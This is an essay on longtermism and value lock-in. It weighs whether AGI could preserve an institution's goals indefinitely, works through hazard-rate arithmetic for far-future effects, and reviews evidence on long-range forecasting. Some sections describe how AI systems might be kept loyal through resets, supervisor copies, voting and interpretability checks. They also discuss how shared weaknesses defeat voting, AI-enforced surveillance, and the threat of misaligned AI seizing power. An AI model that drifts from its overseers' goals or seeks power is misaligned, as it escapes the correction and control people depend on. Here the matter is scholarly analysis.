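The better outcome does not have to be close to ideal. Moving the world from a lasting state worth 3 units a year to one worth 5 does twice as much good as moving it from 8 to 9. This answers the objection that it would be a strange coincidence if a state we could reach soon were one of the best possible states for people in the distant future.

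### How AI could preserve a set of goals

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to record a detailed set of goals, build an institution that keeps pursuing them, and protect it from almost everything that has brought institutions down in the past. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and they do not assume superintelligence.

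A written constitution leaves many questions unanswered, and we can't ask the writers of the Bible what they would have thought about a technology they never imagined. With AGI, an institution could preserve its founders' goals by storing an entire mind, such as an emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had discussed the goals with the founders at length, including how to apply them in awkward cases. Later officials could run the stored mind whenever a new dilemma came up and ask for its judgment. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what the American constitution means.

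Next, the record has to survive without errors. Digital data consist of discrete symbols, so a machine can compare several copies and restore each symbol to the version found in most of them. Suppose each copy of a symbol has an independent 1% chance of damage each year. The chance that damage affects a majority of the copies in a year is about 0.03% with three copies, about 1 in 100,000 with five, and less than 1 in 2 billion with eleven. If a machine repairs the copies every year, the risk of losing the symbol over a million years is about 0.04% with eleven copies. Modern error-correcting codes achieve this kind of reliability with much less storage than full copies.

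Errors can occur in calculations as well as in stored data, but a computer can guard against calculation errors by running each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common answer. The hardware needed per step to keep the overall error rate constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles it.

These methods depend on errors being independent, but a meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy inside it. The institution would therefore also have to keep copies in many places and replace any it lost. Then only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

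### Keeping AI systems loyal

The AI systems that run the institution have to keep learning about the world, so a perfect record does not guarantee loyal behaviour. Error correction prevents faulty processing, but an AI could still change its goals after processing new information correctly. Finnveden and colleagues note that human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions instead of being stored separately from beliefs. If AGI is similar, learning new facts could sometimes shift its values.

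Their main remedy is to give as little power as possible to systems that have been learning for a long time. The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested version. Systems that needed long experience, such as those doing research, could work under supervisors that had learned less and had to approve each new design. For important decisions, the institution could start many fresh copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders, and let them compare their conclusions. Supervisors could also inspect a system's internal computations for signs of disloyalty, if methods for interpreting AI systems become good enough.

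All of this assumes that people can solve the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI system the goals they intend. Nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only a relatively easy version. Aligning human-level systems would be enough, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could stop others from using unaligned AI. The researchers expect that if people deploy powerful AI without solving the problem, misaligned AI systems will end up ruling the world, rather than ordinary politics resuming.

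### Enforcement and outside threats

Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's major powers agreed to set it up. Its AI systems could then command the army, grow the food and run the power stations, so no strike or mutiny by humans could bring it down. It would also have enough loyal AI systems to watch anyone who might pose a threat.

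By their figures, having one AI watch each person round the clock would have cost about $88,000 per person a year in 2022. Renting eight of the chips then common in AI work cost about $10 an hour, and together those chips probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. For eight billion people, the surveillance would have cost roughly $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and another such decade would bring the cost down to between about $290 and $14,600 per person a year. Finnveden and colleagues also doubt that such extreme surveillance would be necessary. The institution might only have to control extremely destructive weapons, unauthorised travel into space, and possibly the spread of a few ideas.

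Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Biological diseases do not infect computers, and an AI civilisation could use nuclear power if dust from an asteroid impact blocked the Sun for years. It would have to settle other star systems to outlast the Earth, but it would have millions of years to do so.

Some threats to the institution remain. An alien civilisation could be stronger than the institution when they first meet, although the models Finnveden and colleagues cite suggest such a meeting is probably billions of years away. Usable energy will eventually run out, and physics may contain surprises on timescales of a trillion years. Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure about cyberattacks, a nearer-term threat, because a hack that does limited damage in a decentralised world might be catastrophic in a centralised one.

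They consider the arguments about storing information and resisting disruption solid, but are less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to give up economic growth and new technology could last that long. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

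### Other ways for early choices to last

MacAskill accepts this case and adds further mechanisms, some of which would give people more control over the future. Leaders who stopped ageing, or who copied their minds into computers, could hold power indefinitely. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People who preferred not to live forever could still design their successors, since most minds created after AGI will probably be artificial and their makers will choose what those minds want. A dictator might then not need secret police, because his subjects would sincerely support him. Even without a dictator, a generation that designed its successors to share its moral views could remove one of the main ways moral views have changed. People may also learn to edit their own minds, which could let a zealot make his faith immune to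 evidence.

The other mechanisms would reduce the disruption that has upset earlier plans. Inventions could no longer overturn the political order once people had discovered every major technology. If power became concentrated in one country or one person, no outside competitor could force a change. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could also let countries make commitments they can't later break, such as a treaty that AI systems enforce or a threat to retaliate after an attack.

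Space settlement might have lasting effects even if no single ruler controls it. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever reaches one first could keep it indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies. The rules for claiming star systems, whether first come, first served or an auction, could therefore shape who holds power long afterwards.

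He also points out that a regime could achieve permanent stability in stages. Leaders who are secure for 10 years may use that time to become secure for the next 20, and those 20 to become secure for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling, 17 of them cover more than a million years. But a regime with a 95% chance of surviving each period has about a 42% chance of surviving all 17, and one with an 80% chance has only about 2%. So the idea depends on leaders becoming very secure early on.

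Gradual entrenchment also makes lock-in points harder to identify. Finnveden and colleagues say that a group might become more certain of its values over hundreds of years, with no clear moment when those values became fixed. The group's first steps might still matter, but a forecast of its final values would have to reach much further ahead.

### Would such an order hold?

Every past order has eventually given way, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that the reasons might no longer apply. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other states defeated it, and a world government would have no rival states. Regimes have also changed because their leaders died, because new technology favoured new values, or because their own soldiers turned on them. History is therefore weak evidence that an order would fall if it had removed all of these causes, but good evidence that they are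 hard to remove. Ending aging might prolong regimes less than expected. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged.

Another objection is that a rigid system would sooner or later meet a problem its founders had not foreseen. Supporters of the technical case can answer that an institution might fix its goals and still change its methods, as a company can keep trying to make money while changing what it sells. It could even allow its values to change only by democratic vote. But changing methods requires learning, which brings back the risk of drift. If the institution bans new technology and philosophy to avoid drift, it may be unable to leave the Earth in time or to cope with a stronger rival. Rigidity may be enough for a million years on one planet with no rivals, but over billions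 of years the institution would have to accept some risk of drift.

Later AI systems may also reject the goals meant to bind them. Majority votes among copies work well against random drift. If each of 101 AI systems had an independent 10% chance of drifting, a majority would almost never drift. But if they all shared a weakness, and the same new argument had a 10% chance of changing all their goals, voting would leave the risk at 10%. Finnveden and colleagues suggest using less-informed copies to catch such changes and keeping the AI systems away from troublesome arguments. This might work, but someone would have to recognise which arguments were dangerous before they spread.

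Minds that reflect for long enough may also all reach similar moral conclusions. If so, institutions that allowed reflection would end up alike, and it would matter less which of them came first. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might refuse to learn it to keep his present desires. This shows that agreement isn't inevitable, though not that it is unlikely when many people take part in the reflection.

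Rivals may prevent any single order from forming. The technical case assumes dominance, so it doesn't address this objection. MacAskill replies that AI may improve so rapidly that a small lead becomes decisive, and that rivals could also create a lasting arrangement, through AI-enforced treaties or through weapons that favour defence. He concedes that past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were temporary. If rivals keep competing, their values may change to whatever helps them win, and the result may be one that nobody chose. Even if that result lasted, nobody could have steered the world towards it by influencing an early settlement.

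Supporters of the argument also have to say what stays the same. A country that wins a race to superintelligence may no longer exist in a hundred thousand years, and its people's idea of freedom may no longer make sense to anyone. MacAskill says he is mainly interested in values, including values that contain a recipe for how they might change. This position is coherent, but the more change the recipe allows, the less we can predict about the distant result from the early choice.

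### The fish in the tank

In August 2026, a writer who uses the name titotal made a broader objection in an entry for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*. It begins with Doug, who has never heard of fish. A friend's tank holds four green fish and one red one, and someone asks Doug how likely it is that green fish outnumber red fish worldwide. Doug should not rely on the tank, because its owner chose the fish for reasons that may have nothing to do with how common they are. If the fish were instead a random sample, and he had started by treating every proportion of green to red as equally likely, he could put the chance at about 89%.

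A rich donor called Dave is in a similar position. He wants to improve the next million years and is thinking of founding a safety-focused AI company. A think tank describes five equally plausible scenarios, four good and one bad. Those five are a tiny, unrepresentative sample of what could happen, so titotal thinks Dave should be as clueless after reading them as he was before.

The analogy allows some exceptions, including the lock-in argument. Suppose Doug learns from a trustworthy article that the mix of colours in pet shops closely matches that in the ocean. He can then answer the hard question about the ocean by answering the easy one about pet shops. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how best to help a poor neighbouring country can still see the value of defeating a candidate who has promised to invade it and kill its people. Titotal accepts that extinction works the same way if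 we count only future humans, since there would be none, but doubts that we know survival would be good. Titotal dismisses other kinds of lock-in as too speculative and absurd to help, and describes them as relying on an all-powerful machine.

The description does not fit *AGI and Lock-in*, which assumes only human-level AI and explains how each part of the institution would work. Calling the scenario absurd doesn't show which part would fail. The point about sampling is harder to answer, and it applies to the technical case too. The authors could examine only the sources of drift and disruption they had thought of, and nobody knows how well those represent the full set. Doug's trustworthy article establishes the link between the pet shops and the ocean, but in the lock-in argument people have to establish the link between the near event and the far future by reasoning alone, because no one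 has seen an institution last a million years.

### What is feasible and what is likely

Finnveden and colleagues say their claims are mostly about whether a lasting order is feasible, which it could be even if nobody ever built one. They allow that almost no one may want to create an institution whose goals they could never revise, and that most people might reach similar ideas after enough thought.

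They do give some reasons to expect lock-in. If there is a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, the world will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, for example, the probability is over 99% within 5,000 years but only about 10% within the next century. This reasoning therefore supports the claim that lock-in will happen some day much better than it supports the arrival premise, which requires lock-in to happen soon enough to forecast.

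There are also reasons to think people would want lock-in. Many rulers have tried to make their power last, and AI-driven growth could make a society rich enough to afford stability easily. AI could also speed up wars and inventions so much that leaders would have to make the world more stable to stay safe for the rest of their lives. MacAskill adds that ideological purges are common in history. In the Albigensian Crusade, which began in 1209, Pope Innocent III's forces killed about 200,000 people in a campaign against the Cathars, a Christian sect, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Such cases are good evidence that people will attempt lock-in if they get the chance, but weaker evidence that an attempt would succeed, since the regimes behind many purges did not last.

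Lock-in might also happen without anyone intending it. Most people hope that developers will align AI systems with human values, but those values change over time. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use mathematical models and simulations to study how social norms might change in a population that often uses AI. They warn that values could become locked in if the AI does not adapt as norms change. This result depends on the models' assumptions and does not show how long real norms would stay fixed.

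MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that events in our lifetimes will have persistently path-dependent effects. He expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of causes other than extinction or AI takeover. This estimate is his own judgment rather than a calculation from data, and it depends on when AGI arrives.

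AI systems could create a lock-in point by seizing power for themselves. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not show that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. An agent won't necessarily seek power by any means just because power is useful for many goals. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. If he is right, there is less reason to expect lasting AI rule. His argument does not offer the same reassurance about human rulers with obedient AI systems, since some rulers have already been willing to kill large numbers of people to stay in power.

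## How durable must a lock-in be for the far future to count?

The persistence premise is that whatever a lock-in point settles will last. We can measure durability by the hazard rate, *r*, the chance per year that a lasting state, or the effect of an action, ends. If the rate stays constant, the chance that the state is still in place after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). The state lasts 1/*r* years on average and has an even chance of lasting at least 0.693/*r* years.

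To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, a lock-in needs an annual chance of ending, *r*, of about 7 in 10 billion. A regime with a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapse each year would be very stable by historical standards, but its chance of lasting 20,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million.

| Chance of ending each year | Even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a billion years |
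|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 years | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,300 years | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million years | 90% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 693 million years | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 6.9 billion years | 99.99% | 90% |

An effect can matter a great deal without lasting a billion years. If the better outcome is worth 1 unit a year more than the worse one, and the lock-in has a constant chance *r* of ending each year, then securing the better outcome is worth 1/*r* units in expectation. That is 1,000 units if *r* is 1 in 1,000 and a million units if *r* is 1 in a million. How low *r* has to be depends on how likely the policy is to make the difference, how much is at stake each year, and what else the money could buy.

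### Both outcomes have to last

Suppose a policy helps create a free world order where there would otherwise have been a tyranny. The policy stops making a difference if the free order becomes a tyranny, or once the tyranny would have given way to a free order anyway, so its effect ends at the sum of the two rates. If the free order has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year and the tyranny would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the effect ends at a rate of 11 in 10,000 per year and lasts about 900 years on average. Making the free order indestructible would extend that only to 1,000 years.

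Tarsney calls the second requirement "complement persistence". A lock-in point can meet both requirements if either of two regimes might take over and each would use AI to preserve its own goals. Meeting both is harder when the alternative to a locked-in regime is an open world, because the open world might later adopt the same values by itself.

### Tarsney's two models

Tarsney imagines a philanthropist with $1 million to give. She could spend it on public health in poor countries, which he estimates would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. He calls this benefit 1 unit. Or she could spend it on reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe, for example by funding research on pandemics caused by new pathogens. He counts only the benefits of this second option that arise more than 1,000 years from now, and asks under what conditions they are worth more than 1 unit.

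The research aims at a target state, in which the part of the universe we could reach contains an intelligent civilisation. To estimate how much $1 million helps, Tarsney assumes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, they could raise the chance of reaching that state by at least one percentage point. That would take about 10^16 hours of work. $1 million buys 20,000 hours, which raises the chance by 2 × 10^−14, or 1 in 50 trillion. He considers this much too pessimistic, since the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the average.

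After the first 1,000 years, what Tarsney calls "exogenous nullifying events" can cancel the effect. A war or a disease might destroy the civilisation that the research had helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or settlers might arrive from elsewhere. After any such event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first 1,000 years. Tarsney assumes that these events have a constant combined rate, *r*.

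In his steady-state model, humanity never leaves the solar system. It produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually, or 600,000 units, for at most 500 million years. If *p* is the change in probability, *v* the value per year and *T* the final date, the expected value is

*p* × *v* × ∫₀^*T* e^(−*rt*) d*t* = *p* × *v* × (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*.

Here *p* × *v* is 0.000000012 units for each year the effect lasts. Even if nothing ever cancelled the effect, it would add up to only 6 units over 500 million years. To be worth 1 unit, it has to last about 83 million years on average, so the research is the better choice only if *r* is below about 0.000000012 a year.

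In the other model, which Tarsney calls the cubic growth model, people begin settling other stars in the year 1,000 and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people, which is worth 30,000 units a year. The expected value is

*p* × ∫₀^*T* (*v* + 30,000 × *n*(0.1*t*)) e^(−*rt*) d*t*,

where *n*(*x*) is the number of stars within *x* light years of Earth, and *T* is now 100 trillion years, when the last stars burn out. Tarsney uses about 22 stars per million cubic light years within the Milky Way, and a density some 76,000 times lower beyond it. Within the galaxy the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so once those stars supply most of the value, cutting *r* to a tenth multiplies the total by about 10,000. The research wins if *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, which means that the effect has to last about 7,400 years on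 average.

| Rate of nullifying events per year | Value if humanity stays on Earth | Value if humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.19 | 449 billion |

Tarsney thinks it plausible but not obvious that the true rate is below the threshold for settling the stars. He finds the threshold for staying on Earth extremely demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves here might alone exceed it. But these thresholds depend heavily on the other numbers. If $1 million reduced extinction risk by 1 in 10 billion and life on Earth became 100 times as valuable, the Earth-bound threshold would be about 0.006 a year, which is 500,000 times as high and so much easier to meet. Both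 models also assume that the money lowers the risk and that survival is better than extinction.

Most of the value comes long before a billion years. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, 99% of it comes within about a million years, even if humanity keeps expanding. Tarsney suggests that we should perhaps be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

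He expects higher rates for efforts to reform institutions or change values than for efforts to prevent extinction, because people can later undo such changes, or achieve them if the first attempt fails. That seems right for ordinary reforms. If AI can preserve a regime's goals as well as Finnveden and colleagues believe, some political outcomes could be exceptions.

### A billion years from now

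The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that we should give no weight in our decisions to effects more than a billion years away. He recommends planning for roughly the next thousand years. One of his arguments is that even if we could tell which actions would help the very distant future, their expected effect on it would be negligible.

For a donation today to produce a trillion extra happy lives after a billion years, it must cause every event in a long chain, and the final result must depend on the donation. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking each century, the chance that it survives a billion years is less than 1 in 10^1,000,000. Schwitzgebel compares this with voting in an election with ten million voters, where the chance of casting the deciding vote is about 1 in 10 million. He thinks the donor's chance must be many orders of magnitude smaller, because hundreds of billions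 of other people with their own plans will have lived closer to that time before a trillion descendants can exist.

A supporter of the lock-in argument will object that the chance of a break doesn't stay at 50% per century after lock-in. Schwitzgebel considers a more generous case. He allows a 1% chance that, if we survive the next 10,000 years, we will almost eliminate existential risk and lock in good values. After that, the arrangement has only a 1% chance of failing per million years. Its chance of lasting a billion years is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. With the initial 1% included, the chance is about 1 in 2 million. This figure doesn't account for whether the donation made any difference in the first 10,000 years.

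The arithmetic is correct, but it weakens the lock-in argument less than it may seem to. A 1% chance of failure per million years is a rate of about 1 in 100 million a year, the last row of the table above. At that rate, Tarsney's research narrowly beats public health if humanity stays on Earth and beats it by a factor of 449 billion if humanity settles the stars. The long-run effects would still outweigh the near ones if we ignored everything after the first billion years.

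### When nobody knows the rate

Schwitzgebel's generous case uses a single rate. But nobody knows the rate, and uncertainty about it changes the result a great deal. Suppose we are 99% confident that the arrangement fails at 1 in 100 million a year, and give a 1% credence to a rate of 1 in 10 billion. At the lower rate, the chance of lasting a billion years is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. So the 1% credence alone contributes a chance of about 0.9%, some 200 times Schwitzgebel's 0.004%. (His initial 1% would shrink both figures equally.)

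Averaging the two rates first would wrongly give a chance of survival of only 0.005%. We want the average chance of survival, and the low rate accounts for almost all the cases in which the arrangement survives. An observer who began with a 1% credence in the low rate should raise it to about 59% if the arrangement survives 500 million years, and to over 99% if it survives a billion. Tarsney points out that uncertainty about the rate therefore makes the effective rate fall over time, even if the true rate is constant.

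Much then depends on whether a 1% credence in such a low rate is justified. The low rate contributes more than the original 0.004% if our credence in it is above about 1 in 20,000. With a credence of 1 in a million, it would hardly matter over a billion years.

Tarsney argues that our ignorance of the far future should make us spread our credences widely. He suggests assigning a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 to settling the stars and, if that happens, at least 1 in 1,000 to a rate no higher than 1 in a million a year. Together these assumptions have a 1 in a million chance of being true, but the research would be worth 47 million units if they were, so its expected value is at least 47 units. He does not use the much stronger assumption here that the rate is as low as 1 in 10 billion.

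Chappell (2022), in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel*, describes two ways humanity might become very hard to destroy. It might spread so widely among the stars that no disaster could reach everyone, or a friendly AI might protect everybody from serious harm. He adds that any non-trivial probability of long survival is enough for the expected-value argument. Schwitzgebel conceded in the comments that a credence of about 1% "might be reasonable", and that dividing the stakes by 100 would still leave them enormous. He later said he might withdraw the concession. They were also discussing survival for a million years, which does not require nearly as low a yearly extinction risk as survival for a billion.

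We have no record of any society from which to estimate a rate of 1 in 10 billion. Being able to describe a scenario doesn't justify giving it a 1% credence, because giving 1% to each of more than 100 mutually exclusive scenarios would bring the total above 100%. Schwitzgebel suspects that people who expect their actions to matter after a billion years haven't grasped how quickly small chances shrink when multiplied. If success requires one lucky event with a 1 in 10 chance every million years, the chance of succeeding for a billion years is 1 in 10^1000.

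The low rate also has to apply to the policy's effect, as well as to the regime's survival. If MacAskill is right that another species would probably replace us if humans died out but most other mammals survived, preventing such an extinction has less than an even chance of permanently changing whether Earth has a civilisation, however secure humanity becomes. This problem is less serious when two self-preserving regimes compete, because the winner would stop the loser from ever returning. In that case a credence of 1% seems defensible, though it rests on the technical argument about AI rather than an observed rate.

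### Letting tiny probabilities decide

Even readers who accept these credences may object to letting very small probabilities decide what to do, which philosophers call fanaticism. They call such probabilities "Pascalian", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a slight chance of infinite happiness is a reason to believe in God. In Tarsney's example, spending $1 million has a 1 in 50 trillion chance of affecting whether civilisation exists in 1,000 years. Most of the expected benefit depends on further assumptions that may be unlikely. He says the overall probability could easily be 10^−18 or less.

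Tarsney suggests measuring the problem by removing the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and seeing how much we have to remove before the ranking changes. If the research ranks higher only because of outcomes with a probability of 10^−18, a tiny cut would reverse the ranking. But if a donor thinks that $1 million lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million, and that humanity will probably settle the stars and become very secure, the cut might have to be 10^−8 or larger.

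There is no agreed theory of when a probability is small enough to ignore. A fixed cut-off would let us divide one large risk into many small ones and ignore them all. Still, the credences that Tarsney needs are partly matters of judgment. For one of his more optimistic scenarios, in which people build structures around stars to power vast numbers of simulated minds, he uses a minimum credence of 1 in a million. An anonymous reviewer suggested that the right figure might be as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

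The 1% credence in a low hazard rate is too large to be a tiny probability of this kind, since people buy insurance against much smaller risks. The probability in Tarsney's example is extremely small mainly because one donation can do so little. A government with good grounds to think it could shift the odds between two lasting regimes by a percentage point would have much less reason to worry about fanaticism.

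### Later risk has to fall

People who want to prevent extinction often argue that the risk is now very high. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that a high risk usually weakens their case. He starts with a model in which every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction. With a risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect about 4 more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to 5, a gain of one century. With a risk of 2%, the expected future rises from 49 centuries to 50, again a gain of one. A higher risk gives us more to remove, but it also shortens the future we would save, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

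The gain is larger when we know that extinction would otherwise have happened this century. Even then, if the risk stays at 20% per century, preventing it adds only 5 centuries on average, because another catastrophe is likely to follow soon. At a constant 0.1% per century, it adds an average of 1,000 centuries.

In one of several changes Thorstad makes to the model, the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the present century if the risk is constant at 20%, and about 50,000 times if it is constant at 0.2%. In another, an action permanently cuts the risk in every century by a tenth, which is worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk begins at 20%. Neither change makes preventing extinction enormously valuable while the risk remains high.

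The case is much stronger if the present is a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk becomes very low. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and next, and 1 in 10,000 a century after that. Removing this century's risk is then worth about 1,600 centuries instead of 1. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the gain drops to about 30 centuries, because humanity probably won't survive it.

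Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Tarsney notes that most of the risks people worry about today were unimaginable a century ago, so future technology may bring new ones. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but perhaps not from engineered diseases or hostile AI. A constant risk of 20% a century is about 0.0022 a year, about 16 times Tarsney's threshold for settling the stars. A stable world order might lower the risk, but in that case part of the high value of preventing extinction comes from the chance that a safe lock-in will follow.

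Some well-known estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk leave out the risk in later centuries. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad examines Bostrom's estimate of the value of reducing extinction risk by 1 in 100 million, which Mogensen used to compare charities. Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth at any time for a billion years. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires a risk of less than about 2 in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists estimate for this century.

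Thorstad applies the same correction to a study of biosecurity by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. In one of their models, spending $250 billion to reduce biological risk by 1% costs between $18 and $50 per year of life saved, if humanity would otherwise survive for a million years. If the total risk is 1% in every century and the spending lowers it only in this century, the cost rises to between $1,800 and $5,000. If the total risk is 20% in every century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

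### How many options have effects like this?

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad thinks the best option rarely has long-run benefits large enough to outweigh the short-run effects of every alternative. He argues that for most actions, the probability of a long-run effect falls faster than the size of the effect grows. If an effect ten times as large is a tenth as likely, each step up in size adds the same amount to the expected value, and the total can become huge. If it is a twentieth as likely, each step adds half as much as the one before, and the total never exceeds twice the first amount.

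His evidence comes from economists and historians who study which past events had lasting effects. By the mid-1950s, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations. About half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences between the most and least heavily bombed areas in population, poverty or consumption. Possible exceptions include the African slave trade, which may have reduced trust in the regions it hit hardest, and the introduction of the plough, which may have shaped the roles of men and women. But other researchers dispute many of these findings, and most of the events also had very large short-run effects.

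These studies are good evidence that the effects of ordinary actions tend to fade. They are weaker evidence about a regime that AI systems actively preserve, because nobody was trying to keep Hiroshima empty after the bombing. But a policy meant to influence a lock-in point is an ordinary action until that point arrives, so its effects may fade before then.

Thorstad adds that long-run gains and losses often cancel out when we have little evidence about either. We also can't choose an option we are unaware of. For example, treating seventeen particular children for blindness on particular days might greatly improve the course of history, but no donor could identify them.

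Thorstad accepts that some decisions escape these objections. His main example is the Space Guard Survey, which the US Congress funded with about $70 million. It has found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Asteroids of that size hit the Earth about once in 6,000 centuries, and Thorstad supposes that an undetected one would have a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. Astronomers can predict impacts well, and extinction would be permanent. At his lowest estimate of 10^13 future lives, he puts the cost at about $7 per life saved, but that figure seems to leave out how rarely impacts occur. Including it gives about $42,000, even if a warning would always prevent extinction. With 10^16 future lives, the cost falls to about $42.

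At ten billion lives a century, reaching 10^13 lives would take 100,000 years. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century, humanity can expect only about 50 billion more lives, and the survey costs over $8 million for each life it saves.

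## Can anyone forecast as far as the lock-in point?

The arrival premise, that a lock-in point is near enough for us to foresee, requires forecasts of politics and invention. Astronomers can predict asteroid impacts because they know the orbits and the laws of motion, but nobody has comparable laws for politics or invention. So we need to know how well people forecast political and technological change decades ahead. Few studies have measured this, partly because properly testing a 25-year forecast takes 25 years.

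### Politics over 25 years

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from experts and checking them. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that participants rated how likely each of three possible outcomes was on a scale from 0 to 10. For example, they might rate the chances that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

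*How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, notes that the "long-term" forecasts in Tetlock's 2005 book mostly covered three to five years. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by then, and no 25-year ones. Many people nonetheless concluded from the book that experts can't see more than five years ahead, and Tetlock himself later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". The drop in accuracy was also smaller than the reviewer had expected from hearing this claim.

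The remaining 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997. In 1988, 13 forecasters, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation, estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters, including 11 proliferation specialists, answered similar questions. They also answered 40 questions about whether countries would split or borders would move, and nine of them specialized in that subject.

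Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, but that score is easy to beat when the events are rare. They therefore compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One is to predict that nothing will change. The other is to give every case a probability equal to the actual frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

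| Subject and horizon | Rule: no change | Rule: actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

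At 10 and 25 years, the proliferation experts clearly beat both rules. When a country declared itself a nuclear power within 25 years, the experts had put the chance at 72% on average, compared with 52% for the non-experts. When a country did not, the experts had put the chance at 9%. Expertise gave no advantage in forecasting border changes. As the horizon lengthened, errors on borders also grew about 2.5 times as fast as errors on proliferation.

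These results count against the claim that nobody can foresee anything 25 years ahead, but the evidence is limited. All the nuclear changes came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, and India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could only answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers had also picked subjects that change slowly and have known causes, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from a small sample of questions in a fairly calm period.

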